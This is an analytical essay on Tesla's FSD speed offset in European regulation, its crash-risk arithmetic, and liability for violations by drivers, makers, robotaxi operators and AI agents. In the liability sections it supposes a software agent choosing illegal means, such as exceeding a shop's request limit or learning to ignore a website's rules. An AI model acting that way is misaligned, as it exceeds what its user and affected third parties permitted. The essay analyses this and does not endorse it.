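Under the original 2024 text of UN Regulation 171, the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit. Tesla sought its exemptions from a later version, the 01 series of amendments. ETSC complained after that version existed, which suggests that the ban is still in it.

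UNECE's ban on offsets is worded more strictly than its requirement to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, which a defender of the offset might cite. The introduction explains that a system must always meet a requirement phrased as "shall", while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't or shouldn't. The paragraph on traffic flow uses "shall aim to", but the ban on offsets doesn't include that qualification.

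The word "default" matters most here because the regulation lets drivers choose to exceed a particular limit, but not set the car to exceed every limit. A driver in a 50 zone may manually set the maximum speed to 55, and the car will comply and show a visual signal. If the limit then falls to 30, the car has to lower its maximum to 30, and the driver must decide again whether to exceed it. With a 50% offset, the maximum would have gone from 75 to 45 without the driver making a new decision.

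The November changes bring Tesla closer to that position, since the offset no longer carries over from one trip to the next. Within a trip, it still carries over from one speed limit to another. If a driver sets 10% and turns from a street with a limit of 50 into one with a limit of 30, the car's maximum speed drops from 55 to 33. Tesla could argue that a setting which expires when the car is switched off is not a "default", but it still does what the ban was presumably meant to prevent.

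The claim about EU rules is harder to confirm. The most relevant EU rule requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The reaction can be a warning sound, a vibration, feedback through the accelerator pedal, or automatic control of the speed (European Union, 2023). Under the parent regulation of 2019, the driver must be able to override the system and switch it off, and it must be on again at the next start. Tesla's offset now returns to zero in the same way.

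The EU rules on speed assistance neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid an offset, so they give ETSC much less support than Regulation 171 does. Legislators evidently wanted drivers to have the final say on speed, and an offset could be seen as another way of giving it to them. But a driver has to act to override speed assistance, usually by pressing the accelerator despite a warning, while a car with an offset can exceed the limit without the driver doing anything.

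Article 39 could in principle override the UN ban, but it exists for technology too new for the rules to cover. A speed offset set as a percentage in a menu is not new, and regulators had evidently considered it by 2024, since they prohibited it by name.

### Misread signs and moving traffic

Traficom reported two reasons for keeping the offset. One is that the car sometimes misidentifies the limit and would drive too slowly without the offset. The other, which the agency attributed to Tesla, is that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it.

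Simple arithmetic undermines the first reason. If the car reads a 50 km/h limit as 30, the driver needs an offset of 67% to reach the legal limit. A 50% offset gets the car to 45 km/h, and a 10% offset gets it to 33. If the car instead reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, a 50% offset allows 75 km/h, two and a half times the real limit.

So an offset corrects small errors in one direction but worsens errors in the other. Since posted limits mostly go up in steps of at least 10 km/h, a 10% offset can correct for a misread sign only at around 100 km/h or above. A driver who notices the mistake would do better to enter the right speed by hand, which Regulation 171 already allows. Tesla more or less gave up this argument when it agreed to the cut.

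The second reason, that a law-abiding car may endanger the speeding traffic around it, is more serious. That general question has its own research, but Tesla also offers evidence specific to FSD. It randomly sampled 708 cases of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic, and in 99.9% of cases it never went faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

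This is decent evidence that the system usually follows other speeding cars rather than leading them, but it doesn't show that following them is safe. Speeding is the norm on many European roads. According to Global Road Safety Facility (2023), between 35% and 75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads, depending on the country. A system that always matches the median driver will therefore often speed by as much as that driver does. The samples also can't justify letting a driver raise the ceiling on an empty street, where there is no traffic to match.

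In its broader safety figures, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on, although it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. But under Article 39, the comparison must be with the requirement that the maker wants lifted. For the speed functions, that means comparing FSD that may exceed the limit with FSD that may not. Even if FSD is far safer than human drivers, it might be safer still without the offset.

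### Who watches the limit

Estonia approved the system despite its speeding. A transport official told Reuters that the speeding remained a concern, but that the driver of a supervised system is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority agreed and said drivers must also ensure the car follows speed limits, Claims Journal reported. Traficom added that anyone can drive an ordinary car above the limit, with or without cruise control.

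These are fair points, but they would justify an offset of 100% as easily as one of 10%. If the driver's responsibility is enough to justify an offset, a regulator has no reason to set a maximum. Cruise control is also different, because a driver who sets it to 55 in a 50 zone has chosen one speed on one road, while a percentage offset applies to every speed limit on the journey.

The argument also assumes that drivers know the limit. A road test by johanna.be, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, gives some reason to doubt this. According to Schock's *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* (2026), the group's testers drove about 400 kilometres over three days in July, mostly on streets with low limits. The group reported in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) that Tesla's FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections it tested in the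 Brussels region. In those sections the car averaged 44 km/h, and more when traffic was flowing freely. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the cases examined in residential zones. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them.

In the great majority of the 30 km/h zones tested, the car's screen showed the wrong limit. Often the car recognised the 30 correctly and then displayed 50. A driver doing 44 in a zone where the screen shows 50 is breaking the law but appears to be well under the limit. Drivers can still read the road signs, and have a duty to, but the screen is supposed to help them do so.

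The cut to 10% limits only the speeding that drivers choose. If a car registers a 30 zone as a 50 zone, it will speed even with the offset at zero, and if the driver adds 10%, it can go up to 55.

The test also has limits, since it was short and a campaign group ran it, only on streets the group cared about. The group did not report how often human drivers speed on the same streets. Figures for urban roads in general suggest that they may well speed about as often as the car did, though a share of drivers is not quite comparable with a share of road sections. Tesla trains the system to imitate good human driving, so it could plausibly have picked up human habits. To its credit, the group also praised the car for being generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and for often giving way.

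The Swedish Transport Administration warned in its letter that "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. This is the best answer to the argument from driver responsibility, because a regulator that approves an offset is making a decision about every car that offers it. Traficom's specialist, Jukka Juhola, made the related point that speeding is very common in Finland, so it may be just as common with this system.

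The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body from the Transport Administration, casts Sweden's vote on the committee. In June it was still working out its position. On a literal reading, a 10% offset satisfies the letter no better than a 50% offset did.

### Can the software keep to a number?

One argument for flexibility is technical and doesn't depend on what drivers want. FSD is an end-to-end system, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data into driving commands. Older driver assistance has separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, so an engineer can write a speed rule into the planning part. Gouweleeuw and Mostert told other regulators that end-to-end systems sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits". They added that such systems are hard to test in the traditional way, which relies on repeating a test and getting the same result. Tesla makes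 the argument more strongly, calling its approach incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations".

That may be true of many driving rules. It would be hard to guarantee that a learned system always leaves the prescribed gap when it changes lanes, because the gap depends on what the system perceives and on what other drivers do. But a maximum speed is about the easiest limit to impose from outside, since simple conventional code can cap the model's requested speed at the permitted one. Tesla already holds the car to 120 km/h on Finnish motorways and has now reduced the offset from 50% to 10% with a software update, so it could presumably reduce the offset to 0% as well.

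The Brussels results suggest that the harder problem is knowing which limit applies. A hard ceiling could also cause trouble in the rare cases when speeding up is the safest way out of danger, although a designer could write an exception for emergencies. Neither problem requires letting the driver choose a percentage. So the Dutch officials' point supports some tolerance for the system's own errors, and perhaps supports Contextual Max Speed, but it gives little support to the offset.

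### What the extra speed does

Kinetic energy, which a crash has to absorb, grows with the square of speed. A car going 10% faster has 1.21 times the energy, and a car going 50% faster has 2.25 times.

Deaths rise faster than energy, because higher speed makes crashes more frequent as well as more severe. Road safety researchers often use Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's power model, in which changing a road's average speed from v₀ to v₁ multiplies the number of fatal crashes by (v₁/v₀)ⁿ. Nilsson used n = 4. Later analyses by Rune Elvik put n at around 3 on urban roads, and a 2019 update by Elvik and colleagues put it above 5 overall.

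| Offset | Speed in a 30 zone | Speed in a 50 zone | Kinetic energy | Fatal crashes, n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 33 km/h | 55 km/h | × 1.21 | × 1.33 | × 1.46 | × 1.61 |
| +50% | 45 km/h | 75 km/h | × 2.25 | × 3.4 | × 5.1 | × 7.6 |

These factors apply if the *average* speed of all traffic rises by that much. They don't give the risk to one driver who speeds while others keep to the limit. Researchers fitted the model mostly to changes of a few km/h, so the lower row of the table extrapolates well beyond the data.

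For a single car, stopping distance is more informative. Suppose a driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 13.3 metres. If a child steps out at exactly that distance, a car travelling at 33 km/h hits the child at about 18 km/h. A car travelling at 45 km/h has barely begun to brake and hits the child at about 43 km/h. So a 10% offset turns a near miss into a collision that the child would probably survive, while a 50% offset could easily be fatal.

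The national effect depends on how many cars use the setting. Finland has about 6,500 cars that can run the system, or 0.24% of its passenger cars, according to Traficom. If all of them always drove 10% faster than they otherwise would, average speed would rise by about 0.024% and fatal crashes by about 0.1%. With around 200 road deaths a year in Finland, that is one extra death every five years, too small a change to detect in the statistics. If a fifth of all cars did the same, average speed would rise by 2% and fatal crashes by about 8%, or roughly sixteen deaths a year. According to the Global Road Safety Facility, ETSC has estimated that lowering average speed by 1 km/h on all EU roads would save about 2,000 lives a year.

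The offset's effect on safety depends on how people would drive without it. Someone who would otherwise do 60 in a 50 zone is safer in a car that goes no faster than 55. If the car refused to exceed 50, that driver might switch the system off, go back to 60 and lose its monitoring and quick reactions as well. This is probably the best argument for a small offset, and supporters of an outright ban would have to answer it. It doesn't justify a large offset, because few people regularly drive at 75 in a 50 zone.

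### Before the vote

The committee met twice after the Dutch approval without voting, and the Commission then postponed the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote at that meeting as possible but not certain.

Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reported on 2 December that the Commission is preparing a draft decision for the meeting. The Commission said in a letter that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to address safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Besides the smaller offset, Tesla has agreed to make drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h and to warn inattentive drivers earlier.

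Twelve member states have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, but Germany has not yet. Finland had hesitated since the summer but recognised it on 10 November, a week after the cut, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). If the committee rejects the system, the existing approvals lapse after six months.

A vote in favour would affect other carmakers as well as Tesla. Once the Commission authorises an exemption, it has to start adapting the rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which the permission Tesla obtained would be open to every carmaker. ETSC objected in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that this made the vote a major policy decision, and that the committee would take it in private, with no formal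 opportunity for outsiders to comment.

### What a threshold needs

A regulator that permits a certain amount of law-breaking needs a way to measure it. Speed is close to ideal for this, but the regulator still has to specify what the percentage applies to. The offset applies to the limit the car has detected, which can differ from the legal limit on the sign. In the Brussels streets where the car displayed 50 instead of 30, "at most 10% over" would have allowed it to go 55, which is 25 above the real limit.

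A regulator also needs a reason for choosing a particular offset. Measurement error would justify a few km/h. Misread signs would justify much more than 10%, and traffic flow would justify an offset that changes with the traffic. Driver responsibility doesn't imply any particular number. The reason that best fits 10% is that many people already drive that way and will switch off a system that doesn't. This is not a bad practical reason, but nobody in the dispute has put it forward with evidence.

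Finally, whoever chooses the offset must be entitled to do so. Drivers can accept a risk for themselves but not for pedestrians. Tesla has an interest in selling cars. RDW is an expert on vehicles, but its task under Article 39 was to judge whether a new technology is as safe as the old rules require, not to decide how strictly people should observe speed limits. Parliaments and city councils set those limits. If a city lowers a limit to 30 km/h to protect children, a committee in Brussels could effectively raise it to 33 for some cars. The committee still has a better claim to choose than a carmaker does, because its members represent elected governments.

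No regulator has set an offset for software agents, so applying this to them takes some inference. The price-collecting agent could have a threshold for how many requests it sends the shop per minute. Requests are easy to count, the load they put on the shop's servers justifies a threshold, and the shop is entitled to choose the number because it bears that load. But if the shop's terms forbid automated collection altogether, there is no numerical limit to which a percentage offset could apply.

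## Who answers for the violation

A car that drives 10% above the limit on its owner's instructions is still breaking the law, even if a vehicle authority has approved the setting. Someone has to answer for the violation, and it could be the user who chose the setting, the maker who offered it, the company that operates a car with no human driver, or the AI agent itself. Answering for it may mean paying a fine to the state or damages to an injured person. Courts deal with the two separately, so one party can get the ticket while another pays most of the damages.

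### The user

American courts held drivers responsible for their automatic devices long before cars could steer themselves. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court upheld Milton Packin's conviction for driving at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. Packin testified that he had set his newly repaired cruise control to 50 and that the car "took off" while he wasn't looking at the speedometer. He argued that he had not been driving and that he had meant to obey the limit. The judges held that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it, and that the offence did not require any intention to speed. They added that Packin only had to touch the brake to switch the device off.

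In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld the speeding conviction of Keith Baker, who was caught driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone after his cruise control allegedly stuck while accelerating. Baker wanted to show that he had pressed the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes, without immediate success, but the trial judge refused to hear this evidence and fined him $10. The appeal judges accepted that a driver would have a defence if the speeding came from an unforeseen event that the driver neither caused nor could prevent. But they distinguished failed brakes, an essential part of any car, from cruise control, to which the driver had "voluntarily delegated partial control".

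Courts have disagreed about drivers who can't stop. The Kansas judges discussed a 1962 Minnesota decision in favour of a driver whose brakes failed without warning at a flashing red light. They also cited a 1966 Ohio decision that reinstated the conviction of a bus driver who ran a stop sign because the brakes failed. In both cruise-control cases, the judges relied on the driver's ability to regain control.

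Neither decision binds courts in other states, and in 1996 Kansas repealed the speeding statute applied to Baker, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *8-1336*. The reasoning still fits driver assistance well, and it applies even more strongly when the user chooses the violation, because Packin and Baker said they had wanted to drive legally, while a driver who sets an offset above zero wants to speed.

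In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of a Tesla driver who tried Packin's first argument after an officer clocked the car at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. "I wasn't driving," the man said, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45* (2026), and he demanded a supervisor. The officer replied that the man could blame the car all he wanted but was still in charge, and cited him for speeding. *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* (Richman, 2026) reported the police department's statement that a driver remains legally responsible when using adaptive cruise control, lane centring or full self-driving. The citation was a police decision, not a court ruling, but *Packin* supports it.

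It is less clear who chose to drive at 64. Carscoops quotes the driver as saying he was using Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, but Richman reports that he was using FSD. With Autopilot, the driver sets the cruising speed, while with FSD's American profiles, the software chooses it. Owners have asked Tesla to let them set a maximum speed again. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, refused and called the idea an "anti-pattern", a programmer's word for a common but bad solution, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026). So the man may have been ticketed for a speed that Tesla's software chose, though under the reasoning in *Packin* that would make no difference.

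If someone dies, the driver can also face a manslaughter charge. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

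Riad was convicted on a plea, so no jury decided whether trusting Autopilot made him less guilty. That trust might have mattered, because prosecutors in a manslaughter case like his have to prove serious carelessness, and a jury could consider what the driver reasonably believed the car would do. A court can convict someone of speeding without considering their state of mind.

### The maker

Under product liability law, a product's maker may owe compensation for harm caused by a defective design or an inadequate warning, even if the user was also at fault.

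In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court considered Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users add their current speed to a photo or video and allegedly encouraged speeding. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car, which had reached 123 mph, left the road and hit a tree. One of them had opened the app shortly before the crash to record their speed. Parents of two of the men alleged that many users expected a reward in the app for recording a speed above 100 mph, and that Snap knew or should have known this.

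The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The appeals court reinstated it because the parents were suing Snap over its product design, not over anyone's post. The appeals court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a case about another crash linked to the filter, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that a maker's duty to design with reasonable care can extend to foreseeable misuse, even if deliberate. It did not decide whether the filter had caused that crash either.

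A speed profile such as Mad Max looks easier to sue over than the Speed Filter, because the car itself does the speeding. The Speed Filter only displayed a number while a human pressed the pedal. But an injured person would still have to show that the extra speed caused the crash or made it worse, and Tesla could reply that the driver had chosen the profile and could have braked.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury may divide the blame between a driver and the car's maker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV.

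McGee had chosen the speed himself, pressing the accelerator to take the car to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. So the case did not concern a speeding feature. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, let the jury consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where it wasn't designed to work, and because it did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot had also locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, once on the day of the crash. He could clear the lockout by shifting into park and back into drive.

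In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides' parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it.

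Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending as of July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

The Chamber and three other industry groups argue in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee's recklessness caused the crash. According to the brief, the plaintiffs said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. None was standard in 2019, and under Florida law a product must be judged by the knowledge and technology of its time. The groups also argue that a maker who offers one safety feature shouldn't owe damages for leaving out others, because that liability would lead makers to offer fewer.

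This argument is strongest for the braking, which could itself cause crashes by stopping the car for hazards that aren't there. It is weaker for the other two features, because Tesla had already told drivers which roads were unsuitable, and the lockouts showed that McGee kept ignoring the warnings. The argument about discouraging safety features would also be weaker in a case about a speed offset, which is hard to describe as a safety feature.

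The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver "primarily responsible". But a company can be one-third responsible for a death and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The size of the punitive award is easier to challenge, since it is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The appeal judges could uphold Tesla's liability and still reduce the punitive damages.

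A bill by Florida state senator Tom Leek would also have limited makers' liability for advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March, Electrek reported, but Leek can reintroduce it.

Even if the verdict survives, it doesn't show how a jury would divide the blame if the car had chosen 62 mph under a profile the driver had selected. The driver's share might well be smaller than McGee's, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. There are few other verdicts to compare, because Tesla had settled many similar cases before trial and courts had dismissed others, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla refused an offer to settle this one for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded.

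### The operator

A driverless car has nobody on board for police to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn and reported the mistake to the company instead.

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. A company that adds a driving system to another company's car can count as the manufacturer, so a notice about a Waymo taxi goes to Waymo, not Jaguar. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit.

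The notice carries no fixed fine, but the department can use notices as evidence when it decides whether to restrict a company's permit, for example by limiting its fleet size or service area. A company that receives several notices for minor speeding could therefore pay nothing, or it could lose permission to run part of its fleet because the notices showed a pattern. A restriction could be a much stronger incentive than a ticket, but only if the department is willing to impose one.

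Florida's rule that the automated driving system is the operator doesn't settle who pays for a violation. Police and courts still need to find a person or company responsible for the system.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the user. It became law in May 2024, but the immunity described below is not yet available because the Act's main scheme depends on further regulations. The government plans to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

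Under the Act, an authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer, will answer for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge that person with the offence. The user-in-charge must still insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends after a short transition period, even if the user has not responded. If a car does not need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on similar duties. The regulator can fine the authorised company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

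To count as driving itself legally under the Act, a car must have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard allows occasional errors, but it would be hard to reconcile with a speed offset, because a car that uses one breaks the limit whenever the road is clear. The standard doesn't help drivers who use driver assistance, so a British driver supervising FSD would be in much the same position as Packin.

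A company that answers for every violation has little reason to sell violations as a feature. If a driverless taxi had a "faster" button that let passengers save time by speeding, the company would receive the violation notices. Tesla can sell a speeding profile for supervised cars partly because the driver gets the ticket.

### The agent itself

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

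The law of human agents already divides responsibility between the person who gives an order and the one who carries it out. American judges often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of that law. Under its rules, a courier may refuse an order to double-park, but a courier who obeys is liable for the violation. The employer is also liable for any harm to other people, because the employer authorised the act. The courier generally can't make the employer reimburse a fine for an act the courier knew was illegal.

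An employer can also be liable for something nobody ordered. If the courier rides or drives carelessly on a delivery and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can usually claim from the employer too. This is called vicarious liability, and it usually applies to employees but not to independent contractors, because an employer has the right to control how an employee works. Someone who hires a taxi, for example, isn't liable for the driver's speeding.

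These rules work partly because the courier can be sued and fined. An AI agent can't be, and the effect of this difference depends on whether the user ordered something illegal or the agent chose illegal means.

A user who orders an AI agent to break the law remains liable for the order. A human courier who doesn't want a ticket has a reason to refuse such an order, and so acts as a check on the employer at no cost to the public. A software agent has no such interest, so it will refuse only if its developer designed it to. The right to refuse unlawful instructions protects a human agent from being punished for someone else's decision. An AI agent faces no punishment, so any case for having it refuse must rest on other people's interests.

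When an AI agent uses illegal means to carry out a lawful request, the victim may have no claim against the user. An employer's vicarious liability normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong, such as negligence. An AI agent can't be negligent because it isn't a person, so there may be no wrong for the user to answer for. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. People are liable for using a tool carelessly, but a user who asked for the cheapest price and had no reason to expect trouble was probably not careless.

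In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed that courts compare an AI agent's behaviour with what the law expects of a reasonable person. When the agent falls short, courts would hold the people and companies who use or deploy it responsible. This would give the victim someone to sue, but a court would still have to choose between the user and the developer.

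The distinction between employees and contractors may help decide who answers for a violation. A user who asks an agent for the cheapest price sets the goal, but the developer largely controls how the agent achieves it, because the developer trained the agent, often runs it on its own servers and can quickly change its behaviour. The user is therefore more like a taxi passenger than an employer. This suggests that users should answer for the illegal orders they give, and developers for the illegal means their agents choose. That is an inference from the rules for humans, and courts have not settled the question.

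It can also be hard to find anyone who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004: when a machine learns its behaviour, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do and its user unable to control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. There is no such gap when the violation is an option the user can select. It is more of a problem when an agent learns the violation by itself, for example by discovering that it can get prices faster if it ignores a website's rules.

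For minor laws, though, a court can hold someone liable without finding them blameworthy. Packin was held liable for what his cruise control did, even though he said he had set it correctly. Legislators could make developers liable in the same way for what their agents do. Whether that is fair depends largely on the penalty, and few people would object if it were a $10 fine.

### The same 10% in three products

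Suppose the following three breaches happen in California. The user has validly accepted the online shop's terms of use, which allow 100 automated requests a minute.

| | Supervised car | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 33 mph in a 30 mph zone | 33 mph in a 30 mph zone | 110 requests a minute |
| Who chose it | The driver, through an offset | The company | The user, through an instruction |
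| Who faces a public penalty | The driver, with a fine and a point on the licence | The company, with a notice but no fixed fine | Normally nobody |
| Who compensates a victim | The driver or the driver's insurer, possibly also the maker | The company or its insurer | The user, if the shop can prove a loss |

The two cars create the same danger, but the driver's ticket would come to more than $200 with surcharges, while the taxi company would pay nothing for a single notice. The passenger in the taxi has done nothing wrong. The Kansas judges in *Baker* cited a comparable 1971 New York case, in which a court found a passenger not guilty of trespassing because someone else had driven the car onto private land.

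An officer who sees either car at 33 would probably ignore it. For the supervised car, that usually ends the matter, because the driver's choice affects one car. The taxi company may have set the same speed for its entire fleet, so an officer who overlooks one taxi may be overlooking thousands of identical violations. California's system can catch a fleet-wide violation only if officers send notices for violations they would forgive in a human driver.

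The software agent's ten extra requests would cost the shop almost nothing. The shop could sue the user for breach of contract, but it would recover little without proof of loss, so it would more likely block the agent. If the user had asked only for the best price and the agent had chosen to send 110 requests, even the contract claim would be harder to win, because the shop would have to show that the user's promise covered whatever the agent did.

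Excessive requests from one user look much like ordinary traffic. But if 50,000 users run the same agent and each sends an online shop ten requests too many per minute, the shop receives half a million extra requests a minute and its site may go down. Each user would have caused a tiny part of the damage. Only the developer could have foreseen the total or stopped it with a single change.

### Is it enough to make the user liable?

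Several European vehicle authorities and the American regulator have relied on the driver's responsibility, and this has advantages. Police know whom to ticket, and courts don't have to examine software to find out why the car was speeding. If makers had to pay for everything, some drivers would probably take less care. Holding users responsible also leaves them free to decide what risks to run with their own money and licence.

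Holding the user liable works reasonably well when the only consequence is a fine, but less well when someone is hurt, because a fine goes to the state and the victim needs compensation. Most drivers can't pay for a serious injury out of their own money, so the victim can usually collect only about as much as the user's insurance covers.

When Benavides died, Florida did not require most drivers to carry any insurance for injuries to other people. California now requires $30,000 of cover for each injured person. The jury valued Angulo's harm at $70 million. Defendants in Florida generally pay only their own share of the damages, so McGee was responsible for $86 million of the $129 million in compensation. He had settled with the plaintiffs earlier for an undisclosed sum, but it is very unlikely that one motorist paid close to $86 million. If Tesla had owed nothing, most of the loss would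 have stayed with Angulo and Benavides' family. In the Riad case, a judge ordered $23,000 in restitution for two deaths, though the families could also sue for damages.

User liability comes closer to being enough in Europe, where EU law requires car insurance of more than a million euros per injured person and Britain requires unlimited cover for injuries. For self-driving cars, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to prove a software defect against a large company. The insurer can then recover the money from a maker who was at fault. A similar rule for driver assistance would address much of the concern about victims without ending the driver's responsibility.

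Users of software agents have no comparable system. Laws generally don't require them to buy liability insurance, and developers don't need to check that users could pay for the damage they cause. An online shop may not even know who the user is.

Holding users liable also assumes that they understand what they chose. Drivers who used Tesla's "Average" profile may not have understood that it allowed rolling stops, and a driver whose screen shows the wrong limit, as in the Brussels tests, may not know that the car is speeding. A court could convict such drivers anyway, because *Packin* and *Baker* both treat speeding as an offence that requires no intent. That is defensible when the driver could have read the road sign, but less so when the maker has encouraged the misunderstanding.

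Tesla has suggested more than once that its cars drive themselves. In 2016 it released a video of a car driving on Autopilot with the message that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", Marquette University Law School noted. The footage later turned out to be staged. More recently, Elon Musk told drivers they could text while using Full Self-Driving, and California ruled that the feature's name was false advertising, according to Richman. A maker can increase sales by telling customers that the car drives itself, and still protect itself in court by arguing that the customer was driving.

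The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human in a partly automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The term fits a driver misled by a screen or a product name better than it fits McGee, who had received plenty of warnings. Britain's 2024 Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The offence, like the immunity for users, is part of a scheme that the government planned to complete in 2027.

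Fining the user gives the maker hardly any reason to change the product. Suppose one speeding trip in 2,000 ends in a $240 ticket. The expected cost to the driver is 12 cents a trip, which many people would happily pay to arrive a minute earlier. The maker pays nothing and may sell more cars. If a million drivers use a speeding setting twice a day, they get about 1,000 tickets a day, or $240,000 in fines. That is too little per driver to change anyone's habits, but if the company that designed the setting had to pay the fines, it would owe almost $88 million a year.

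Drivers should still pay some tickets themselves. Someone who drives at 64 in a 45 zone and could have braked has little to complain about. But the maker decides how fast the setting lets the car go, what the screen displays and how often the car warns its driver, and fining the driver doesn't affect those decisions. In the United States, the pressure to change them comes mainly from recalls and from lawsuits like *Benavides*, and both usually begin after someone has complained or been hurt.

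Software agents have no recall system like the one for cars, so lawsuits matter more. When Amazon objected to a shopping agent that used its site on behalf of customers, it sued the developer, Perplexity, rather than the customers.

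## Whether strict compliance is itself unsafe

When courts and regulators ask who should answer for a violation, they take for granted that the car should have obeyed the rule. Tesla disputes this for speed limits, arguing that a car which keeps to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. That is one version of a more general argument:

1. In some situations, breaking a traffic rule is safer than obeying it.
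2. A driving system can recognise those situations.
3. Permission to break the rule there will not spread to other situations.
4. So designers should let the system break the rule in those situations.

Hardly anyone denies that strict compliance with the law is sometimes unsafe. If a child runs into the road and the pavement is empty, most people would want a self-driving car to swerve onto the pavement. People disagree about how common such situations are and whether they include ordinary speeding.

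### Slow cars in fast traffic

The best-known evidence that slow driving is dangerous comes from a 1964 study by David Solomon, a researcher at the US Bureau of Public Roads, of more than 10,000 drivers who had crashed on rural highways. He compared their speeds with the average on the same roads and plotted the crash rate per mile against the difference. The curve was U-shaped. Drivers near the average speed crashed least, and those who drove much slower or much faster crashed more. On this evidence, a car doing 55 mph among cars doing 65 would be safer if it sped up.

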